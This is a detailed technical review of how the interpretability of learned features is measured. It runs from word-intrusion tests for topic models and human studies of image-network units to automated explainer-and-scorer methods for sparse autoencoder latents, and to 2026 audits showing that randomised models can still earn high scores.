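One topic learned from *New York Times* articles had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. A researcher reading this list might have called it a politics topic and ignored the last word. In the test, seven of the eight people picked *taxis* as the intruder. Since the model had placed *taxis* in the topic, at most one person can have found the real intruder, so the topic's precision was at most 0.125. By contrast, a topic with the words *artist*, *exhibition*, *gallery*, *museum* and *painting* scored high.

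Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia. The topics from the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to appear together more often than others, did worst with the human judges. Yet in three of the six comparisons, the CTM gave the highest probability to the words of new documents, which was the usual measure of quality. On a second measure, how high a model ranked the words that actually appeared, it was best in five of six.

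Some of this may come from the test itself. Chang and colleagues note that in a CTM the intruder might come from a topic closely related to the one being tested, which makes it harder to spot even when the five words fit together well. They also found that within each type of model, the versions that predicted new documents better tended to have lower precision, but each of these trends rests on only three versions per collection. The results are good evidence that predicting well does not guarantee topics people understand, but weaker evidence that one comes at the expense of the other. The CTM also did worse than the other two models in a companion test, in which people saw the start of a document and picked the topic that did not belong to it.

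*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) applied word intrusion to a method much closer to sparse coding. The method represented each word as a list of numbers, most of them zero and none negative, learned from the contexts in which words occur. For each position in the list, people saw the words with the highest values plus an intruder, which they had to pick out. They succeeded far more often than with singular value decomposition, a standard method that gives every word a non-zero value in nearly every position. Rotating the axes of a singular value decomposition leaves its reconstruction error unchanged, so minimizing that error does not favor meaningful axes, whereas a penalty on non-zero values does depend on the choice of axes. By 2012, the year of the face neuron, judges with no stake in the result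 had therefore confirmed that individual sparse features of words could be meaningful.

### Why text had this test and images did not

A similar test was technically possible for images. A researcher could have shown people five patches that excite one unit and one patch that excites a different unit. Online workers were also available. Chang and colleagues mention that other researchers had already used Amazon Mechanical Turk to label images.

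The most likely reason for the difference is that the features had different uses. People browsed document collections by topic, and some websites displayed the topics to their users, so a topic that nobody understood was a defect in the product. Image features were mostly inputs to a classifier, which can use features that nobody understands. Image researchers could also compare their features with cells in the visual cortex and with the Gabor function, while topic modellers had no such comparisons. Lists of words are also easy to judge. Few people could say which of six oriented edges does not belong, or whether being unable to tell would mean the unit had failed.

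### Choosing the more activating image

The first well-controlled test of this kind for units inside an image network came more than ten years after activation maximization. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine reference images that strongly activate a feature map of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and nine that activate it least. The participants then had to predict which of two new photographs activates the map more, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

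One version used reference images computed with the method of *Feature Visualization*, and the other used real photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with computed images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without reference images. They were also more confident with photographs, and on average 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider (72% with computed images against 91% with photographs). With only one reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for computed images and 73% for photographs.

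Computed images therefore do carry information about a unit, but less than photographs, the simplest alternative. Photographs may have an advantage in this test because the two images that judges choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues argued that this is the right test because people want explanations of how a network treats real images. Computed images may still be better for other purposes, such as revealing responses that no photograph in the collection triggers.

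Borowski and colleagues also addressed the suspicion that published figures show only the best units. Participants did slightly better on feature maps picked for their interpretability than on randomly picked ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18 for computed images and 0.59 for photographs). This is reassuring, although an experiment with ten participants could easily miss a moderate difference. Experts did not do significantly better than other people either. A person can choose correctly without being able to name the feature. The researchers admit that they were often surprised by participants' correct answers and could not tell how the participants had reached them.

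### Newer networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the test to 767 randomly selected units from nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the references were photographs. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although some were much larger and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Computed images helped less than photographs for every network where both were tested.

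But a score of 80% depends on which test images are used. The two test photographs had the most extreme activations in the whole ImageNet set. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with the same reference images but less extreme test photographs, starting near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to 50% when they were computed images. It fell further for test photographs nearer the middle of the range.

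One possible explanation is that the less extreme photographs activate a unit for a different reason, which the reference images don't show. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate peak of very high activations to support this. People had apparently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it usually responds. The butterfly unit in AlexNet had raised the same doubt about top-activating examples, and this result extends it to units chosen at random.

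Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, then found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the exact middle of a unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for units of a vision transformer, a newer type that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The participants still saw the images that activate the unit least, so they could rule out the photograph that resembled those without knowing what the unit responds to.

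In 2023 the convolutional network scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues compared each score with its own baseline and concluded that the order reverses, because the transformer scored about 26 points above its baseline and the convolutional network 23. But if the gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement, the convolutional network stays slightly ahead, with 23 of 40 possible points (57.5%) against 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%). It is safer to conclude that the original test could not rank the two networks.

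Colin and colleagues designed two replacement tests that have no wrong answer to eliminate. In one, people study a feature's top images and then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. A click at a point of average activity scores 0.5, and a click at the most active point scores 1. In the other, people describe the feature in their own words, and a language model measures how similar different people's descriptions are. The features were latents of sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers.

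| Network | Training | Clicks (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better on both tasks than the last four networks, which are the same size. The comparison may favour networks trained to classify, because Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs. They found that features active in a small region of the image were easier to interpret than diffuse ones, though that correlation is based on six networks.

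The last column of the table is the most relevant to the early papers. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels, but their clicks were least accurate for that model and their descriptions agreed least. A person can feel sure of a feature's meaning after looking at its top images and still be wrong, and researchers before 2015 usually had only that feeling as evidence.

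Human tests are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures that match human judgments. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced several such measures, including one for how clear a feature's example images are. It checked them in user studies, where the measures often did better than the participants. By these measures, interpretability differed strongly between common networks, whereas the human scores of 2023 hardly differed.

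## How sparse autoencoder latents are scored automatically

A sparse autoencoder can have too many latents for people to evaluate, so researchers have used language models instead. One model, the explainer, is given texts on which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. Another, the scorer, is given only this description and some new texts, and predicts where the latent is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the latent's recorded activity.

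### From a latent to a score

The first step is to draw latents at random. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the procedure of SAEBench, a suite of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, and sampled 128 latents from each autoencoder. Random sampling removes the suspicion, raised by many early figures, that somebody picked the best cases. But it can't cover latents that are almost never active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the language model Gemma 2 9B. In an average layer, 30% of the 131,000 latents were active at most 200 times, and half of those were never active.

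Researchers then record each latent's activation at every token and collect texts that activate it. Jin and colleagues gave the explainer 15 such texts, with the active tokens marked and their activations attached, and asked for a description of at most 30 words. For one latent, the marked words were mostly "round" and "circular", in phrases about a bowl, craters on the Moon and a mosquito bite. The explainer described the latent as responding to words for round or circular shapes.

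The scorer received this description with 15 new texts and had to list the texts in which the latent should activate at least once. Six contained "round" or "circular", and one of those six was about the eleventh round of a racing series. A scorer would list that text if it looked for the word "round", but not if it took "shapes" in the description literally.

The explainer is not given the texts used for scoring, so a description that fits only the original examples will score badly. Each prediction is also checked against the latent's recorded activity, whereas early papers included nothing that could show a researcher was wrong to call a filter a pen stroke.

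### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had the scorer predict a number for every token. The score, called simulation, is the correlation between the actual activations aᵢ and the predicted ones pᵢ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose the tokens "she", "liked", "the", "round" and "bowl" have activations of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. A scorer that predicts 10 for "round" and 0 for the rest gets 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97. If it puts the 10 on "bowl" instead, the correlation is 0.

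Researchers usually compute simulation scores on a few texts that all activate the latent somewhere, so the scores are little help in judging whether a description also fits texts that it shouldn't. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' study, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Simulation is biased towards the description "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, over "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow.

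Detection asks about whole texts, including inactive ones. If the scorer recognises 4 of 5 active texts and correctly rejects 5 of 5 inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

(4/5 + 5/5) / 2 = 0.9

Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and so does answering "inactive" every time, however many inactive texts there are. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive and 100 active texts per latent. They took ten active texts from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as the strongest.

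Detection can still give a high score to a description that is too broad. If one in 100 randomly chosen inactive texts contains "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" misclassifies only that one and scores (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. If half the active texts contain "won't", the narrow description scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Paulo and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested using inactive texts that activate similar latents.

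In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the description. Paulo and colleagues' instructions to the scorer include an example about positions in American football, where a text with "tight end" marked counts as a match and one with "about" and "men" marked does not.

The same description can score well by one of these methods and poorly by another. Paulo and colleagues report a latent described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. This description scored 0.9 for fuzzing, since the scorer could identify whether a marked word was such a verb, but 0.43 for detection, since the description was too vague about the kind of text. Another description, of web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 for fuzzing and 0.19 for simulation, because the scorer identified the addresses but not the part of each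 address that activated the latent. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores.

The newer scores are also cheaper to compute. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with an open model, using 100 texts per latent, would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

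All three scores rely on the text that activates a latent, which works poorly for some latents. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the language model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6. They therefore added a test that changes a latent's activation and measures how well a description fits the text the model then writes. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones.

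### Intruder tests

A latent may get a low detection score because it follows no clear pattern or because the explainer described a clear pattern badly. An intruder test avoids the second problem because it uses no description. The judge only has to find the example that does not belong, as in word intrusion for topic models.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the test to a model that predicts protein structure. A language model received four stretches of protein on which a latent was active and one intruder on which it was not. For 17 of the 141 latents, the language model found the intruder at least 50% of the time, which was the paper's pass mark. Guessing would find it 20% of the time.

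They also tested the judge on 20 artificial features, each marking a single kind of amino acid, so the pattern was obvious. When the judge could write only 16 tokens, it was right 17% of the time, no better than guessing. With 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time. Without this control, they might have attributed the judge's failure to the latents.

A rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found the intruder in 36.3% of all trials, compared with 34.3% for the language model judge. Of the 17 latents that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with this rule. Passing therefore shows mainly that a latent prefers one kind of amino acid, and is weak evidence that it represents a biological function.

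To test for function, Jedryszek and Crook had a model describe the 17 latents and checked the descriptions against protein databases. The claims about amino acids held for all 17, but claims about context, such as that a site binds zinc, held in 11 of the 16 cases they could test. So even a latent with a real pattern can have a partly false description.

### From neurons to millions of latents

Bills and colleagues developed the procedure for neurons, which are part of the language model itself. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, and scored the descriptions. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of them were not very interesting neurons. One likely reason for the low scores is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short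 description can cover.

Later that year, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the same test to latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 five texts that strongly activated a latent. GPT-3.5 then simulated the latent on five other strongly activating texts and five random texts that activated it to some degree. They included the strong texts because a sample of only 640 tokens would otherwise rarely contain a high activation. Scores were much lower with random texts alone, but the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

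Those alternatives were principal components, ICA, random directions, and the model's own neurons or coordinates. Bell and Sejnowski had compared the first two on photographs in 1997. In the early layers of a small language model, latents scored far higher than all of the alternatives. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. Kurtosis, which early papers used as an index of sparseness, predicted these scores poorly, with a correlation of no more than 0.24.

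Cunningham and colleagues printed the descriptions of the first five latents under an arbitrary ordering, so the examples were not chosen for clarity. The descriptions scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", sounds reasonable but did not predict the latent's activations.

Another team in 2023 trusted human judgment more than any automatic score. They trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model, and one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater scored 412 bands of activation, from weak to strong, on a scale that went up to 14. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater typically could not guess what a neuron responded to. Hiding the labels prevented open favouritism, but the ratings still came from one person with a stake in the result. Latents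 also scored higher than neurons when a language model predicted their activity and the predictions were compared with the real activity by correlation.

Paulo and colleagues then made the procedure cheap enough to use on millions of latents. They estimated that describing a million latents with an open model would cost $200. Checking the descriptions by detection costs almost $6,000 per million.

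### Typical scores

The studies in this table cover different language models and autoencoders.

| Study | Score | Typical value | Value from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Fuzzing | 0.76 (median) | 0.5 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Detection | 0.74 (median) | 0.5 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Detection | 0.66 to 0.69 (means) | 0.5 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Simulation | 0.57 to 0.71 (means) | 0 |
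| Chanin | SAEBench | 0.84 (mean) | Depends on the share of active texts |
| Jin and colleagues | SAEBench | 0.88 to 0.92 (means) | Depends on the share of active texts |

The third and fourth rows come from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which scored the same autoencoder on four collections of text. The fifth row comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) and is for a widely used autoencoder with about 65,000 latents.

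The higher SAEBench values do not mean that those latents are clearer. Jin and colleagues' score is the share of texts the scorer classifies correctly, without balancing active and inactive texts. In their example, if the six texts with "round" or "circular" were active, a scorer that answered "none" would be right on nine of 15, or 60%. Paulo and colleagues' test is also harder because a tenth of its active texts come from the bottom of the latent's range.

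The baseline for Paulo and colleagues' scores is slightly above 0.5. Descriptions assigned to latents at random scored 0.51, but latents from an untrained autoencoder scored 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, so training accounts for about 0.2 points of the typical score.

Papers often use such scores to compare autoencoders, and the differences can be tiny. Jin and colleagues tested five training methods. One scored 0.876, and the other four scored between 0.912 and 0.924. Chanin calculated, for a different autoencoder, that two single results must differ by 0.016 to be reliably different, which is more than the 0.012 between the highest and lowest of those four scores.

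### Agreement with people

The scorer stands in for a human reader, so its predictions should resemble a person's. Jin and colleagues tested this with three people and 30 latents. Each person looked at the same examples as the explainer, wrote a description, and used it to predict activity on 15 new texts per latent, or 450 in all. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, the scorer in the study. The latents' scores from people and from the model agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.74 (0.63 to 0.86 across the three people).

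The two figures differ because most texts are easy to judge. If a person and a model each labeled 20% of texts active at random, they would agree on 68% (0.2² + 0.8²). A mismatch rate of 2.7% is about 12 of the 450 predictions, but a single prediction moves a latent's score by 1/15, or 0.067. When most latents score around 0.9, a few such changes can reorder them. The model is therefore a good substitute for these readers on individual texts, but is less reliable for deciding which latents are clearest.

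The people wrote their own descriptions, so the study compares the whole procedure and not just the scorer. Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, whose scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. Two models from one company may make the same mistakes, so this correlation is weaker support than the agreement with people.

Paulo and colleagues asked people more directly how well a description fit the active tokens in a text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Across 81 latents, fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Fuzzing may have an advantage here because it, like the human rating task, involves judging specific tokens.

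### Choices left to the researcher

Researchers still make choices when scoring is automated, and among the most important is which examples to give the explainer. Paulo and colleagues found that top-activating examples lead to narrow descriptions. For one latent, an explainer given only the texts that activated it most strongly produced a description of a buffer that separates or protects things. With examples from the whole activation range, the description also included the words "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

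For another latent, the top examples led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague statement about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. The wider sample was better on average, but a low score for a single latent may be due to an unlucky choice of examples.

Researchers can score only the latents that activate on the texts they use. When Paulo and colleagues switched to texts closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share of latents that were never active fell from 15% to 1%. The latents that were active scored about the same on both collections.

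Researchers also choose the models and write the prompts. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, larger explainers produced better descriptions up to a point, with Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human writer all getting similar scores. Using a smaller scorer lowered the scores for the same latents and descriptions. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made little difference. Jin and colleagues prompted the explainer to be neither too specific nor too broad, so the descriptions depend on how the model interprets that instruction. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the texts, the examples drawn, the explainer and the wording of descriptions to measure how much each affects the scores.

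### Image latents and labelled photographs

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* is the closest modern parallel to the early work, since it uses photographs and needs neither an explainer nor a scorer. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the latents with labels that people had given to two collections of photographs. One collection shows birds, labelled by the colour, shape and pattern of their parts, and the other shows everyday scenes, labelled by the objects in them.

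A latent counts as on in a photograph if its activation is above zero. Its match with a label is

F₁ = 2 × (photographs with both) / (photographs with the label + photographs with the latent on)

Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies, and a latent is on for 80 birds, 60 of which do. Its F₁ is 120/180, or 0.67. For each label, the researchers looked for the latent with the highest F₁, much as Le and colleagues had searched for the best face detector.

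One concept may be divided among several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also allowed combinations of up to three. After choosing the first latent, they set aside the labelled photographs it covered and looked for the latent that best matched the rest. A combination is on if any of its latents is on. In the example, a second latent that added 25 of the missing striped birds and five other photographs would raise the F₁ to 170/210, or 0.81.

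Combinations consistently matched the labels better than single latents. They work when each latent covers different cases of the same concept, such as striped bellies on small birds and striped bellies on large ones. In the example Klotz and colleagues give, however, one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies. Their rule handles this badly because it would also count every plain belly and every striped wing.

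Like Le and colleagues, Klotz and colleagues used an untrained network of the same size as a control. They subtracted its score because larger autoencoders produce more matches by chance. They also tested random activations. The matching scores dropped clearly in both cases, but three measures from earlier work failed at least one of these checks. One hardly changed between trained, untrained and random latents, and on another, the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones.

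Across a collection of images, a latent can match a label only because the two things often appear together. If most ducks in the photographs are on water, a latent for water will match the label for ducks. To tell such cases apart, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in an image at a time, such as turning a bird's plain belly into a striped one or removing an umbrella from a street. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye.

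The test then measured whether the matched latents turned on when the feature appeared and off when it disappeared. Suppose that in 100 edited pairs, the latents for the added feature turn on 40 times and off 5 times, a net change of +0.35. The latents for the removed feature turn on 5 times and off 30 times, a net change of −0.25. The score is the difference between the two, 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. Untrained and random latents scored close to zero.

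The same autoencoders did not always score best on both tests. For one type of autoencoder trained on the birds, the match with labels improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday photographs, autoencoders whose latents matched the labels better were no more likely to respond correctly when an object disappeared.

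## What audits of automated scores have found

A latent can get a high automated score for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned, much as a random filter can produce clean stripes. Four studies tested these scores in 2026. Some of their headline results sound more damaging than the details justify, but together the studies raise serious doubts about rankings of individual latents.

### Autoencoders with random parts

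In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of their weights at or near random values. A latent's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights are the direction it adds to the reconstruction. These correspond respectively to the filter and the basis function of an early unit.

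In the frozen-decoder version, each latent has a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only the encoder. In the soft-frozen version, each direction also starts at random, but training can turn it by up to 37 degrees, so its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights are random, and training adjusts only the decoder and each latent's activation threshold.

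If the usual tests measure learning, all three should do much worse than a fully trained autoencoder. For the description score, the researchers drew 200 latents from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 texts, then classified 50 active and 50 inactive texts, so guessing would give 0.5. Fully trained latents averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88 (the abstract gives 0.87). The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

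The table shows three other tests for the same type of autoencoder. Reconstruction is the share of the variance in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how accurately one latent, chosen using labels, predicts a concept such as sentiment (guessing gives 0.5). Editing measures whether changing latents can change one fact in the model's answers without changing others.

| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
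|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract says that the partly random versions match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single version achieved all three scores. The appendix also qualifies this claim. Across several layers and two language models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

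The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If r is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This new direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the latent's cosine with u can be about 29 times what is typical by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out a close match with the feature but not a partial one.

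Freezing the decoder randomises a part of the autoencoder that isn't used to calculate the description score. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a trained autoencoder, so that each latent kept its pattern of activity but received another latent's direction. The description score stayed at 0.790. Korznikov and colleagues' result is still surprising, because their encoders had to learn to work with nearly random directions, but their score of 0.88 came from latents whose encoders were free to learn when each latent should be active.

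The frozen encoder is the more direct control, and its low scores are consistent with other studies. When Chanin gave an autoencoder random weights and set a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active, the description score fell from 0.790 to 0.694. Guessing does not necessarily give 0.5 on that version of the test. Paulo and colleagues found in 2024 that latents from an untrained autoencoder scored only slightly above guessing. Random patterns of activity therefore score worse than learned ones, though sometimes by less than one would hope.

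Korznikov and colleagues also ran the description test only once. In Chanin's repeated runs with 200 latents each, the average had a standard deviation of about 0.010, so the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. A gap of 0.02 is too small to show whether the soft-frozen latents were slightly worse or equally good.

The same paper has stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. The researchers created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these three matched only three directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth type recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others,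 all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial directions were active independently of one another, which is probably not true of real features, but the researchers could check the results against the true directions.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend training the three partly random versions alongside any new design and comparing the results on each test.

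### Patterns that come from the text

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the network under study instead of the autoencoder. They applied sparse autoencoders to language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language. The automated metrics still gave good scores, as Chen (2026) notes in a review of earlier work in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

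The patterns probably come from the text. In the simplest case, a random network represents each word by its own random list of 2,304 numbers, scaled to length 1. A latent whose encoder weights copy the list for "round" outputs 1 for that word and typically a value within about 0.02 of zero for any other. The description "the word 'round'" would be correct, so its high score would be justified. A real network also mixes in information from neighbouring words, but with random weights it can still keep different words apart.

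Similar structure may explain why some latents with a frozen encoder score well. In Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison, about 160 of 73,728 latents were active per token, so the average latent was active on about 0.2% of tokens. A random direction with such a high threshold selects the few tokens furthest along it. In a trained language model, tokens with similar uses tend to have similar activations, so the selected tokens may well have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same with random directions in BERT.

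The descriptions can still be true despite these results. A high score is evidence that a latent's activity follows a pattern in the text, but not that the network learned the pattern. Testing whether the network learned it requires a comparison with an untrained copy, the control that Le and colleagues used for the face neuron.

### Repeating the test with different choices

Van der Ben and colleagues asked whether a latent keeps its score when researchers change details of the procedure that should not matter. They studied autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 latents per experiment. They compared four collections of text, five random draws of example texts, two explainers, and four wordings of each description. For comparison, they tested three types of autoencoder. The scorer was always Gemini Flash.

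Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which measures whether the texts that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that contain the concept in its description. The table gives the percentage of variance they attributed to each source.

| Model and score | Collection | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Type of autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
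| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to about 100, so the percentages leave out lasting differences between latents. In every row, the combined percentage for the four choices of procedure is much larger than the percentage for the type of autoencoder. A small difference between two papers' scores is therefore weak evidence that one autoencoder is better, unless both papers used the same procedure.

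The collection of texts is a special case, because a latent can behave differently in different kinds of text. One latent in the study responded to infections and diseases in ordinary prose, while the explainer described it as responding to computer viruses in program code, and both descriptions may be right. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text, so a real difference in the latents' behaviour is a less convincing explanation there.

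The large effect of the draw should be interpreted more cautiously than it is in the paper. For each draw, the researchers took 10 texts from the 100 that activated a latent most. On Pythia, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the texts had been sampled independently and at random for each latent, these averages should hardly differ. With 239 latents and a typical standard deviation of 0.3 within a draw, chance would move an average by only about 0.3/√239, or 0.02.

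On Apertus, a different model with different latents, the averages followed almost the same sequence: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something must have shifted the scores of many latents together, possibly a random seed that picked the same positions from every latent's ranked list of texts. The procedure was still unstable, but much of the 50% may reflect this set-up rather than how much scores usually depend on the examples.

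In the paper's most striking example, all five draws led to nearly the same description of one latent, about algebraic equations and variables. The detection score was 0.65 each time, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The paper correctly concludes that changes in the description cannot explain this instability. But four of the five simulation scores are within 0.1 of the average for all latents in the same draw, so most of the variation was not specific to this latent.

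A shift that affects all latents equally does not change their order, so the researchers also compared rankings. They took the ten highest-scoring latents from each of two runs and divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one. They then divided this overlap by the value expected by chance. For detection on Pythia, the ratio across draws was 2.09, meaning the two top tens shared fewer than one latent on average, compared with about 0.4 by chance. For simulation, the overlap was slightly below chance. Rewording the descriptions changed the detection ranking much less, and about nine of the top ten latents stayed the same.

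Part of this instability comes from how coarse the detection scores are. In the paper's examples, they are only ever 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. Many of the 239 latents must therefore have tied, and a top ten drawn from ties is partly arbitrary. Testing each latent on more texts would reduce the problem.

The scores also have different weaknesses. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For detection, it was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus when only the explainer changed. For fuzzing, it was only 0.24 on Pythia and 0.27 on Apertus when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same. A fuzzing score that depends this much on wording is a poor basis for choosing between latents.

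Van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer in each model and did not vary the scorer. They call their variance estimates approximate and do not claim that the results hold for all scorers, layers or autoencoders. They suggest repeating any evaluation with several draws before using it to compare autoencoders or select latents.

### How an average can be steady when individual scores are not

Chanin repeated SAEBench's description test five times on one autoencoder, each time with a new random sample of 1,000 latents. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 across runs. An average can be much more reliable than the individual scores that go into it, so this need not conflict with van der Ben and colleagues' results.

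If individual scores have a standard deviation of s and vary independently, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of

s/√n

With n = 1,000 and a result of 0.004, s is about 0.13, so individual latents differ from the average by about that much, even though the average hardly changes. Part of this spread is real, because some latents are easier to describe than others.

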